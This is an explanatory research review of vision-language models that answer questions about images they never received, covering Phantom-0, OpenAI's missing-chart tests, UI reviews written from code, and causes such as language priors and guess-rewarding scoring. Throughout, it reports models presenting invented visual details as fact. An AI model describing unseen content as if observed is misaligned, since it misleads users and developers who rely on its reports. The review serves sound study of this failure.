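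B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM (a set of difficult medical questions) and 75% of MMMU-Pro (university-level questions in many subjects). The questions do leak answers, but these percentages overstate how many can be answered from the text, because they include lucky guesses. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM both have five options per question. If the three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on about 49% of those questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would still remove about half of each set.

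The filter also explains why GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA in the table is only 15.4%, worse than chance, even though it was given the images. B-Clean had removed every question GPT-5.1 answered correctly from text alone, so it could get a remaining question right only if the image changed its answer. On MicroVQA, that evidently happened too rarely to bring its score up to chance. Images helped much more on MMMU-Pro. None of the three models had answered any of the remaining questions correctly without images, but each answered about 70% of them correctly with images. These models do use images, though much more on some benchmarks than on others.

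To test how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text alone, Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, though it had the advantage of having been trained on the same kind of question. Its explanations resembled real X-ray readings, although it had never seen an X-ray. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, so that model too may have learned patterns from these datasets.

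When Asadi and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing. This explanation is tentative because the added sentence also asked for a reason for the chosen answer, and only GPT-5.1 was tested this way.

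Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model was given an image of the screen it describes. A model that describes a disabled Pay button as grey will often be right even without an image, because most disabled buttons are grey.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

Before the Phantom-0 study, OpenAI had measured a similar failure by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counting how often a model answered anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older model o3 answered 87% of the time and GPT-5 with thinking enabled answered 9% of the time. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), a Chinese version of the launch announcement, gives o3's rate as 86.7%.

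Asadi and colleagues nevertheless list GPT-5 among the models with high mirage rates. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

- OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests from which it had removed important content such as an image, and rewarded the model for admitting the problem. The chart test closely resembles that training.
- A question about a chart often asks for a particular value or label, which is hard to invent plausibly. Many Phantom-0 questions, such as the one asking for the type of tissue on a slide, have an obvious range of likely answers.
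- OpenAI counted answers that its grader classified as deceptive. Phantom-0 counts every answer without a caveat, including general advice and empty replies.
- OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with thinking enabled. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning turned off.

Neither team reports testing models on the other's questions, so it isn't known how much each difference contributes. The first difference is probably important, because a model can learn to recognise one kind of incomplete request without learning to check for missing images in general.

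The improvement on charts did not last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, splits the chart test into a version whose prompt has strict rules for the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", and a version with lenient rules.

| Model | August 2025 test | December 2025, strict format | December 2025, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
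| o3 | 86.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI partly blames the format rules. A model that may output only an integer cannot say that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the rule. That accounts for much of the 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time under lenient rules, 20 points more often than GPT-5.1. The strict rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 therefore seems both worse than GPT-5.1 at reporting a missing image and more likely to follow format rules.

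The strict version is relevant to software that reads a model's output automatically. A testing tool might require a reply of "pass" or "fail" for each screenshot, or a form with a field for the button's colour. If the format has no value for "no image received", a model can report a missing image only by breaking the format.

OpenAI estimates that the rate of deceptive answers in ordinary ChatGPT use fell over the same period, from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can therefore become more honest on average while getting worse when an image is missing.

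### Results for newer models

The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include a score for missing images. OpenAI instead estimated how often deceptive behaviour would occur in typical conversations, where missing images are presumably rare. It also found that GPT-5.4 asked for context less often than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, and it lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. Answering without asking for missing context is similar to describing a missing image, although the tasks differ.

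Several studies from 2026 removed the images from other benchmarks. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 55.2% without them, which corresponds to a mirage score of 59%. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models through an API, and for 46.1% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer without the image. Both results show that newer models can still answer many visual questions from text. They don't show how often the models would have mentioned the missing image if they had been free to do so.

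Refusal rates are closer to what a developer needs to know. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, also removed all the views and counted how often each model said it could not answer. Three open models, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, never did. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relationships but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A single average, such as the 60% from Phantom-0, can hide differences this large between types of question.

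Letting models answer "unknown" does not necessarily stop them from answering questions about an image they were not given. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven open models had this option. With no image, six of them never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of the six, Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B, could evidently use the option, since they chose it for about 80% of questions when the image was present but covered in heavy noise.

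*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested the most recent commercial models on a related task, in which the model does receive an image. The researchers edited an essential part out of each of 452 pictures and asked whether that part was visible. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly answered yes for 35.6% of the edited pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 23.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20.6%. Human annotators answered correctly for 97.6% of them. All three models were right on at least 97% of the unedited pictures, so they could recognize the parts when they were present. These errors are misreadings rather than mirages, but they show that current models still sometimes report what a picture would usually contain.

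Nobody seems to have published a Phantom-0 rate for the models of late 2026. Their mirage rates could be much lower than those of 2025 models, but they could also be higher, since the rate rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

### What this means for missing screenshots

Phantom-0 does not appear to include interfaces. The printed examples cover 17 of its 20 categories, and the closest to an interface are circuit diagrams, floor plans, number plates and newspapers. The other three categories fall within the same broad fields as the first 17, and none of those fields is software. OpenAI's test used charts. These studies therefore don't measure how often models invent descriptions of screens.

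The Phantom-0 results are still good evidence about failed uploads. If a developer writes "What is wrong with the layout in this screenshot?" and the upload fails, the model receives the same kind of request as in Phantom-0, a question about an image that isn't there. Models from several companies answered such questions as if the image were present, across very different subjects, and there is no obvious reason why screenshots would be an exception. A coding agent whose screenshot tool returns nothing is in a similar position, although it can usually try again.

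The rate for screenshots could be higher or lower than for X-rays. A developer's request often comes with source code or an error message, which gives a model more material for a plausible description. The same material might let it answer part of the question honestly and ask for the screenshot to answer the rest. The type of question probably matters too, as it did for Gemma 4.

An old screenshot may be harder to notice than a missing one. For example, an agent might look at a picture of the checkout page taken before the click that caused the problem. Ahmed and colleagues mention stale screenshots as a case where a model answers as if it had the right image. They did not test interfaces, but their test with a wrong image of the same kind is the nearest equivalent.

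The results are much weaker evidence about cases like the checkout log from the first section, where nobody suggested that the model had a picture. A model could pass every Phantom-0 question by asking for the image and still report, in the checkout case, that the Pay button was greyed out.

In the medical results, Gemini 3 Pro tended to find diseases when the prompt asked for a diagnosis. A developer who asks what went wrong in a session is also asking for a diagnosis. If the same bias applies to interfaces, the invented details in a session summary will more often be error messages and disabled buttons than ordinary working screens.

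## How accurate are interface reviews written from code or design files?

In an early test of interface reviews written from text alone, designers judged 52% of GPT-4's suggestions accurate. A model reviewing an interface this way has no image, but it has much more relevant text than a model whose screenshot failed to arrive. Later studies used newer models and compared text with screenshots. None of them counted ungrounded visual claims separately, so their scores also reflect bad advice and missed problems.

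### GPT-4 and the design file

In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built a plugin for Figma, a popular design tool. The plugin turns a mockup of one phone screen into JSON, a structured text format, with an entry for each button, icon or picture that gives its type, text, position, size and colours. GPT-4 received this file and a set of design guidelines, but no image of the screen, and listed the ways the screen broke the guidelines. The researchers had also tried a model that could read screenshots, but it did considerably worse.

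Three designers rated GPT-4's suggestions for 51 mockups. They judged 52% of the suggestions accurate, 19% partly accurate and 29% inaccurate. But they often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa for their accuracy ratings was 0.112, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers had also chosen mockups with room for improvement, which made real faults easier to find. In a separate study, 12 designers corrected mockups and ran the plugin again. The accurate share fell from 52% on the original screens to 39% in later rounds, and the inaccurate share rose from 20% to 35%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the corrected screens had fewer real problems, which led GPT-4 to report false ones. A finished product probably resembles the corrected screens more than the originals.

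Another 12 experts looked for problems by hand in 12 mockups, with six experts on each. GPT-4 made 63 suggestions about the same mockups, and 38 were helpful. GPT-4 and the experts together found 100 distinct problems. This gives two scores:

- Precision is the share of reported problems that count as valid. GPT-4 scored 38/63, or 0.603, and the average expert scored 0.829.
- Recall is the share of all known problems that a reviewer found. GPT-4 scored 38/100, or 0.380, and the average expert scored 0.336.

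GPT-4 found slightly more problems than a single expert did, but it also raised more false alarms. Its recall is typical for a single reviewer. According to *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), one of the original studies of this kind of review found that individual evaluators caught 20% to 50% of the problems.

An accurate but useless remark lowers precision here, so precision doesn't measure truth. The experts lost some points for reporting problems outside the guidelines they had been given, which is different from describing something that isn't there.

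GPT-4 found nine problems that all six experts missed. Eight were subtle, such as poor text contrast, unclear labels and small misalignments. Coordinates and colour values are good evidence for contrast and alignment. The experts found 62 problems that GPT-4 missed. Eight of these required an advanced visual understanding of the screen, and 11 an understanding of the app's purpose.

### False descriptions and bad advice

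GPT-4 sometimes reported that elements overlapped when they did not. The design file gives each element's bounding box, the upright rectangle that contains it. In one mockup, the boxes of some photos overlapped but the photos themselves did not. Two round photos show how this can happen:

1. Each photo is a circle 100 pixels across, so its box is a square with sides of 100 pixels.
2. The first box has its top-left corner at (0, 0) and the second at (80, 80). The boxes share a square of 20 by 20 pixels.
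3. The centres of the circles are at (50, 50) and (130, 130). The distance between them is √(80² + 80²), or about 113 pixels.
4. The circles would touch only if their centres were 100 pixels apart or less, so there is a gap of about 13 pixels between them.

"The boxes overlap" follows from the coordinates. "The photos overlap" is an ungrounded visual claim unless the file also gives their shapes.

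GPT-4 also failed to recognise that items of different sizes were centred on each other. Suppose an icon 24 pixels tall starts 100 pixels from the top of the screen, and the label beside it is 16 pixels tall and starts at 104. Their top edges are four pixels apart, as are their bottom edges, but both are centred at 112. A model that compares only the edges will call them misaligned. Here the file contains enough information to show that the claim is wrong, so the model's mistake is one of arithmetic. One designer described a harder case, in which the boxes were out of line but their contents looked aligned. The boxes' coordinates alone would not show that.

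Other errors came from poor design judgement. On one screen, a thicker line marked the selected tab. GPT-4 correctly reported that the lines under the tabs differed in thickness, but treated this as an inconsistency to fix. Making them equal would have removed the sign of which tab was open. GPT-4 also recommended text labels for icons that most people already know, such as an X or a shopping bag. These suggestions rest on true descriptions of the screen, and some designers rated the comment about the tabs as accurate, so the 29% of suggestions rated inaccurate is not the rate of ungrounded visual claims.

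An older model, GPT-3.5, made far more unsupported claims. It reported 228 problems in the 12 mockups, and only 23 of those reports were helpful. It tended to apply one guideline to every element of a type, for example by calling the font of every piece of text hard to read. Some of those claims will have been true, and Duan and colleagues think GPT-3.5 made most of its helpful reports by chance.

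Eight of the 12 designers who used the plugin did not consider its mistakes dangerous, because they expected a person to catch them. These designers had the mockup open and could check the review against it, unlike a developer who reads a review of code without opening the page.

### Repeated reviews of source code

In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o review the HTML, CSS and JavaScript of 30 open-source websites. It checked each site against ten well-known usability principles, such as preventing errors and keeping users informed. For each principle, it stated whether the site had a problem and rated the severity from 0 to 4. The researchers repeated the review in three separate sessions.

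Any two sessions agreed on 82% to 85% of the judgements about whether a problem existed, and gave the same severity about 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of the agreement about whether a problem existed, because GPT-4o found one in about 81.5% of its ratings. Two sessions that reported problems at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time (0.815² + 0.185² ≈ 0.70). After a correction for chance, agreement between pairs of sessions averaged 0.50.

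Agreement between runs doesn't show that the reviews are accurate, because a model could make the same mistake in every session. Platt and colleagues make this point too, and they did not compare the reviews with experts' reviews.

In one published example, GPT-4o reported that a site had no loading indicators or confirmation messages, citing about ten lines of a page containing a search form. Those lines cannot establish that nothing appears after a search, since a script elsewhere might display a message. GPT-4o had the rest of the code, so it may have checked, but running a search in a browser would be a more direct test.

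The sessions agreed little better than chance on "consistency and standards", with an average kappa of about 0.08. GPT-4 had done well on the same principle when working from design files, mostly by comparing sizes and alignment. It may have done better there because the design files supplied these measurements directly. But the two studies used different models and interfaces, and a kappa based on 30 sites is imprecise.

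Platt and colleagues also report two measures of agreement across all three sessions that are hard to reconcile. Fleiss's kappa was 0.500 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.000234. For yes-or-no judgements with no missing answers, the two are almost the same quantity. If κ is Fleiss's kappa and n is the total number of judgements, then:

α = κ + (1 − κ) / n

With 900 judgements, alpha should be 0.5 + 0.5/900, or about 0.501. The paper attributes its near-zero alpha to the statistic being conservative when one answer is much more common than the other. Fleiss's kappa makes essentially the same correction, so this can't explain the gap between kappa and alpha.

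The alpha probably comes from a calculation error, since a kappa of 0.50 fits the agreement percentages. Swapping the rows and columns of the data would produce a value near zero, because the calculation would then compare one session's 300 answers to different questions instead of three answers to the same question. If all three sessions reported problems equally often, the result would be about −0.002.

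### Code, screenshots or both

Several studies have varied the input while keeping the task the same. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models compared two web pages built for the same request and chose the better one or declared a tie. The test had 654 pairs, and the table shows how often each model agreed with expert judgements. Screenshots showed each page as it first loaded.

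| Model | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

Code was more useful than a screenshot for every model, and adding a screenshot to the code raised agreement by less than three points. Human judges reached 84.6% agreement. The models also had to score functionality, interactivity and code quality, and an opening screenshot shows little of these, so code's advantage doesn't mean that it is better evidence of how a page looks.

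Li and colleagues ran a second test on 502 cases, each asking whether a page could perform a certain task. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, recognised 90.0% of the tasks that worked, but only 72.1% of the tasks it approved did work. For UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the pages, 82.4% of the tasks it approved worked, but it recognised only 70.3% of the working tasks, partly because it sometimes failed to carry out a task that was possible. Each was right in 75.1% of cases.

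GPT-4.1's errors resemble a common kind of ungrounded visual claim. For example, a model may read code meant to grey out a Pay button and report that the button turns grey, even though a bug prevents this.

*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 111 pages with display problems, including covered elements, crowded buttons and overlapping text, and asked models to repair them. Models did better with only the code than with only an image, and supplying both helped little more. The task favours code because the repair is made in the code. Every page had a real problem, so the test could not show how often a model would invent one.

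A screenshot may add little partly because models neglect it when it conflicts with the code. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) studied models that received a page's HTML, which contained a repeated pattern, and a screenshot in which one element broke it. The models sometimes described the odd element correctly but still wrote code that restored the pattern.

Reviews based on images alone have not been clearly better than GPT-4's reviews of design files. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) gave GPT-4o the screens of a web system about mineral research and production, and the model found 21.2% of the problems that experts had found. By the same measure, GPT-4 found about 32% (29 of 91) when it reviewed design files. The interfaces and experts differed, so the gap doesn't show that text is the better input.

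*Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (Duan, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Figma study, used screenshots instead of design files. Experts rated the validity of comments on app screens. Gemini 1.5 Pro's comments averaged 0.45 with a simple method and 0.47 with a longer one in which models checked and revised the output. Human designers' comments averaged only 0.56.

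The models were also poor at marking the part of the screen that a comment described. The researchers scored each marked box by dividing its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two covered. GPT-4o scored 0.233 without examples or other help, and 0.345 with the full method. So a model can mark the wrong place even when it has the evidence for a visual claim.

### Accessibility checks

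Accessibility reviews are a useful test because some rules, such as those on contrast, have exact answers. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.5 the HTML of 662 pages, half with known violations and half corrected. They had first removed all scripts and embedded style rules to reduce noise. They compared Kimi's reports with those of axe-core, a rule-based checker that loads each page in a browser.

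Kimi still reported "layout" violations, a category that includes both colour contrast and the order in which the Tab key moves through a page, so not every layout report was a visual claim. Some colours may have remained in the attributes of individual elements, but Kimi would have had no basis for a claim about any other colour.

The paper concludes that Kimi was strong on semantic problems, such as missing labels, and weak on layout, because its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for semantic problems and 0.48 for layout. The rates at which each checker reported problems suggest a different conclusion. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before the agreement column, assuming the checkers' reports were unrelated.

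| Category | Reported by axe-core | Reported by Kimi | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 45% | 91% | 48% | 46% |
| Semantic | 82% | 85% | 71% | 72% |
| Layout | 40% | 57% | 50% | 49% |

Agreement was close to chance in all three categories. The semantic score was high because both checkers reported semantic problems on most pages. For layout, axe-core was about as likely to find a problem on pages where Kimi reported one as on pages where it didn't. The study provides no evidence that Kimi's reports were reliable, but it doesn't prove they were false, because axe-core also makes mistakes.

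*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models against expert audits of scholarly websites. Each of the 250 cases pairs a page with one accessibility rule, and the experts had reported a violation in 78 of them. The coding agents in the table received a list of the rules to check.

| Reviewer | Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | Page in a browser | 0.90 | 0.36 |
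| GPT-5.5 | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Saved source files | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | Saved source files | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 agents | Browser tools | 0.56 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 found more violations when given a screenshot and accessibility tree than when it read source files as a coding agent, but its instructions and tools also differed between the two setups. Claude Code, reading source files, found more violations than GPT-5.5 did in either setup. Browser tools helped most with keyboard problems. Agents with browser tools found nine of the ten violations of two keyboard rules, while GPT-5.5 found none of them from the screenshot and accessibility tree.

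The precision figures may be too low. Mishra and colleagues counted a rule as satisfied whenever the audit report did not mention a violation, but an auditor may have missed one or not looked for it. The agents with browser tools raised 53 apparent false alarms, and the researchers noted that 27 of these might be real violations. If all 27 were real, those agents' precision would be 0.78.

Only seven of the 78 violations concerned colour or contrast, so the study provides little evidence about visual claims. GPT-5.5 found four of the five text-contrast violations using the screenshot and tree. The agents with browser tools found three, even though they had a tool for measuring contrast.

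In another version of the test, a model given a screenshot and accessibility tree could answer "undetermined". It did so in 92 of the 250 cases, including 27 of the 78 violations. The precision of its violation reports was 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.5's without that option.

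## Why do models state what they have not seen?

A model given only a click log may report that the Pay button was greyed out. The log contains no evidence of the button's colour, so the claim most likely comes from the many descriptions of such buttons in the model's training text. That doesn't fully explain why the model presents a guess as a fact. The wording of the question may contribute, as may the way developers score models and train them on images. Some of these explanations have better experimental support than others, and nearly all the experiments used photographs, medical images or general-knowledge questions rather than interfaces.

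### Text written by people who could see the screen

A language prior is a model's tendency to produce what is likely given text alone, without evidence from an image. Bug reports, tutorials and design reviews often pair a symptom with a description of the screen, such as "I clicked Pay and nothing happened, the button is greyed out." The people who wrote them were usually looking at the screen, so they had no reason to say that they couldn't see it. A model that continues this pattern will tend to mention a grey button when given a description of four clicks on Pay.

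Such text probably also exaggerates how often screens look wrong. Suppose the button is grey in 300 of 1,000 failed payments and normal in the other 700. Users mention its appearance in 60% of the grey cases but only 5% of the normal ones, because a normal button is hardly worth mentioning. Their reports describe 180 grey buttons and 35 normal ones. A model trained on these reports would learn that the button is grey in 84% of failed payments, when the true figure is 30%.

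Ahmed and colleagues suggest a similar bias for images, which people tend to collect because they show something noteworthy. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many diseases from missing medical images. They propose that a model without an image answers as if it had one of the images that usually accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer, and the sum runs over the possible images v, each weighted by how likely the model considers it. This formula is an assumption about how models behave, but some of the Phantom-0 answers vary as they would if each model were picking from a range of likely images. When Asadi and colleagues asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. At one reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro said that a missing newspaper was in Spanish,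 and at another it said Chinese.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why learning to predict text leads to guessing. They compare a model that writes statements with a classifier that judges whether statements are valid, using a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. If the model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, then:

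err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

In this formula, err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the classifier misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false answers, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after this stage of training.

Suppose a birthday never appears in the training text, and the text always answers such questions with a date. The model has no basis for ranking any of the 365 dates above the others, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the valid statements, which makes err_iiv one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". If δ is zero, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%.

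The colour of one shopper's button is also missing from the training text, but it has only a few likely values, so a guess will often be right. Kalai and colleagues' formula covers only false statements, so it leaves out these correct guesses. The rate of ungrounded claims could therefore be much higher than the error rate.

Language priors are the most plausible explanation for the checkout example, and models' high scores without images show that such priors are strong. The link to bug reports is still a conjecture, which researchers could test by comparing a model's guesses about screens with the descriptions in its training text.

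### Questions that take the screen for granted

"Why is the button grey?" presupposes that there is a grey button, but it also tells the model something about the screen, so the model can fairly begin, "If the button is grey, as you say…" When a user asks "What is wrong with this screenshot?", the question presupposes that the model has a screenshot but doesn't say how the screen looks, so any description has to come from the model.

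Assumptions in a prompt affect the answer. Asadi and colleagues raised mirage rates by adding a false attachment count or an instruction to rely on the visual evidence. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it explicitly that the image was missing. But a false attachment count is a false statement, which is stronger than a presupposition.

Some of the effect of prompts may also come from pressure to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues told the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. That instruction makes no claim about the image, but it discourages the model from commenting on the image.

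Even small changes of wording can affect whether a model admits it hasn't seen something. Ben-Levi and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions about images without changing their meaning, then removed the images. For some questions, one wording led to an admission that the image was missing and another led to a confident answer.

When a question already presupposes an image, also presupposing a particular object may make models only slightly more likely to invent an answer, though the evidence is weak. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced photographs with black images and asked nine open vision-language models questions about them. The models invented answers to 43.8% of the questions about whether an object was present and 48.7% of the questions about where things were, which usually presuppose that the objects are there. The two sets of questions also differ in other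 ways, so even this small gap may have another cause.

In the checkout example, the developer's question presupposed a fault but not a screen, so presupposition explains the colour less well than the fault.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine scored answers strictly as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer that contains some hallucinations.

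They argue that developers choose and tune models by these scores, and so end up with models that guess. Their proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

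This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3:

- A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering.
- At 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good.
- At 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average.

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives 3. It also reports how two OpenAI models answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction to guess when unsure.

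| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When prompted with only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. With a 3-point penalty for each error, GPT-5-mini would average −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told to guess, so its caution depends heavily on the prompt's instructions.

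Models also misjudge how likely they are to be right, so incentives are only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how abstentions and errors would be scored. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four averaged less than zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

These experiments changed the prompt, not the training, so they don't show that accuracy scores made the models guess in the first place. Hong and Quan's paper contains more direct evidence, apparently by accident. They tried to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers by training it on pairs of responses, in which they marked the response to the real photograph as better than the response to a black image. The rate of invented answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

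Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to use the image, but their choice of training examples suggests another explanation. They selected the pairs with a rule that, they later found, counted many refusals as invented answers. On their main test, about two thirds of this model's responses labelled as invented answers were refusals (46.9 of 72.4 percentage points). Much of the training therefore probably penalised the model for refusing, and it stopped refusing.

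Penalties for wrong answers would reduce false visual claims more than ungrounded ones. Suppose 95% of disabled buttons are grey, and a model knows only that a button is disabled. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, calling the button grey earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. The penalty discourages riskier guesses, but the model still gains by making this one. To discourage ungrounded claims, a grader would have to check what the model received as well as whether the answer was true.

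### What training on images rewards

A vision-language model learns from images paired with questions and answers. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Training rewards a model less for looking at the image when the answers are easier to predict from the questions. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Suppose every training question asks whether a disabled button is grey, and the screenshot always shows the answer. If half of the buttons are grey, looking at the screenshot removes one bit of uncertainty per question. If 90% are grey, it removes only 0.47 bits, and if 99% are, 0.08.

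That reward is still above zero whenever images carry any information, so this argument matters most where the answers can be worked out from the questions alone. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

A simpler problem may matter more. If every training question comes with the right image, training never teaches the model what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct images. Its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong images also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%. Training on ordinary examples almost eliminated the original model's limited ability to decline.

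Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images had little effect, and the mirage rate was still 77.3%. The rate fell to 6.1% when the examples to decline also included blank and wrong images. The content of the training examples strongly affects whether this model answers without evidence. Most of these tests used a single small model, though, and commercial developers may already train on missing images, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

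### Do models notice that the image is missing?

A model might describe a missing image because it has no internal signal that the image is missing. Hong and Quan used linear probes to look for such a signal. Each layer of a model represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labeled examples, then test it on new ones.

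Hong and Quan ran each of their nine models on 1,000 questions, once with the photograph and once with a black image of the same size. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to distinguish the two conditions using the hidden state at the last piece of text. In eight models, the probe was at least 99.6% accurate at every layer. In the ninth, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe failed at the first layer but reached 100% accuracy by the fourth. This model brings in image information through separate connections, which may explain the delay.

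The models invented answers to between 1.1% and 99.4% of the questions about black images. Even the worst model contained some information about the black image internally.

A probe can read a signal that the model itself doesn't use. Imagine a hidden state with two numbers. The first is 1 for a black image and 0 for a photograph, and the second represents the usual answer to the question. If the rest of the model multiplies the first number by zero, the black image can't affect the answer. A probe has its own weights, so it can still read the first number. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Hong and Quan did not do this. They cite work by Zhang in which probes could often read the correct answer from a model's middle layers when its output was wrong, but changing the internal signals had no effect.

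It is also unclear whether the probes detect that an image is missing. A black rectangle has no edges, colours or textures, so it is easy to tell apart from an ordinary photograph. Probes trained on visual noise partly address this concern, but a test with real photographs of very dark scenes would be more convincing. After a failed upload, the model may receive no image at all, which is another kind of input.

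Hong and Quan also measured how much a black image raised the models' probability of outputting statements such as "The image is completely black", and how much it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. These measurements gave four categories, shown here for six of the models. "Little effect" includes some refusals.

| Model | Invented answers | Black image barely registers in output | Registers, but little effect on answer | Registers and has an effect, but model answers | Registers and has an effect, and model refuses |
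|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 0.0% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

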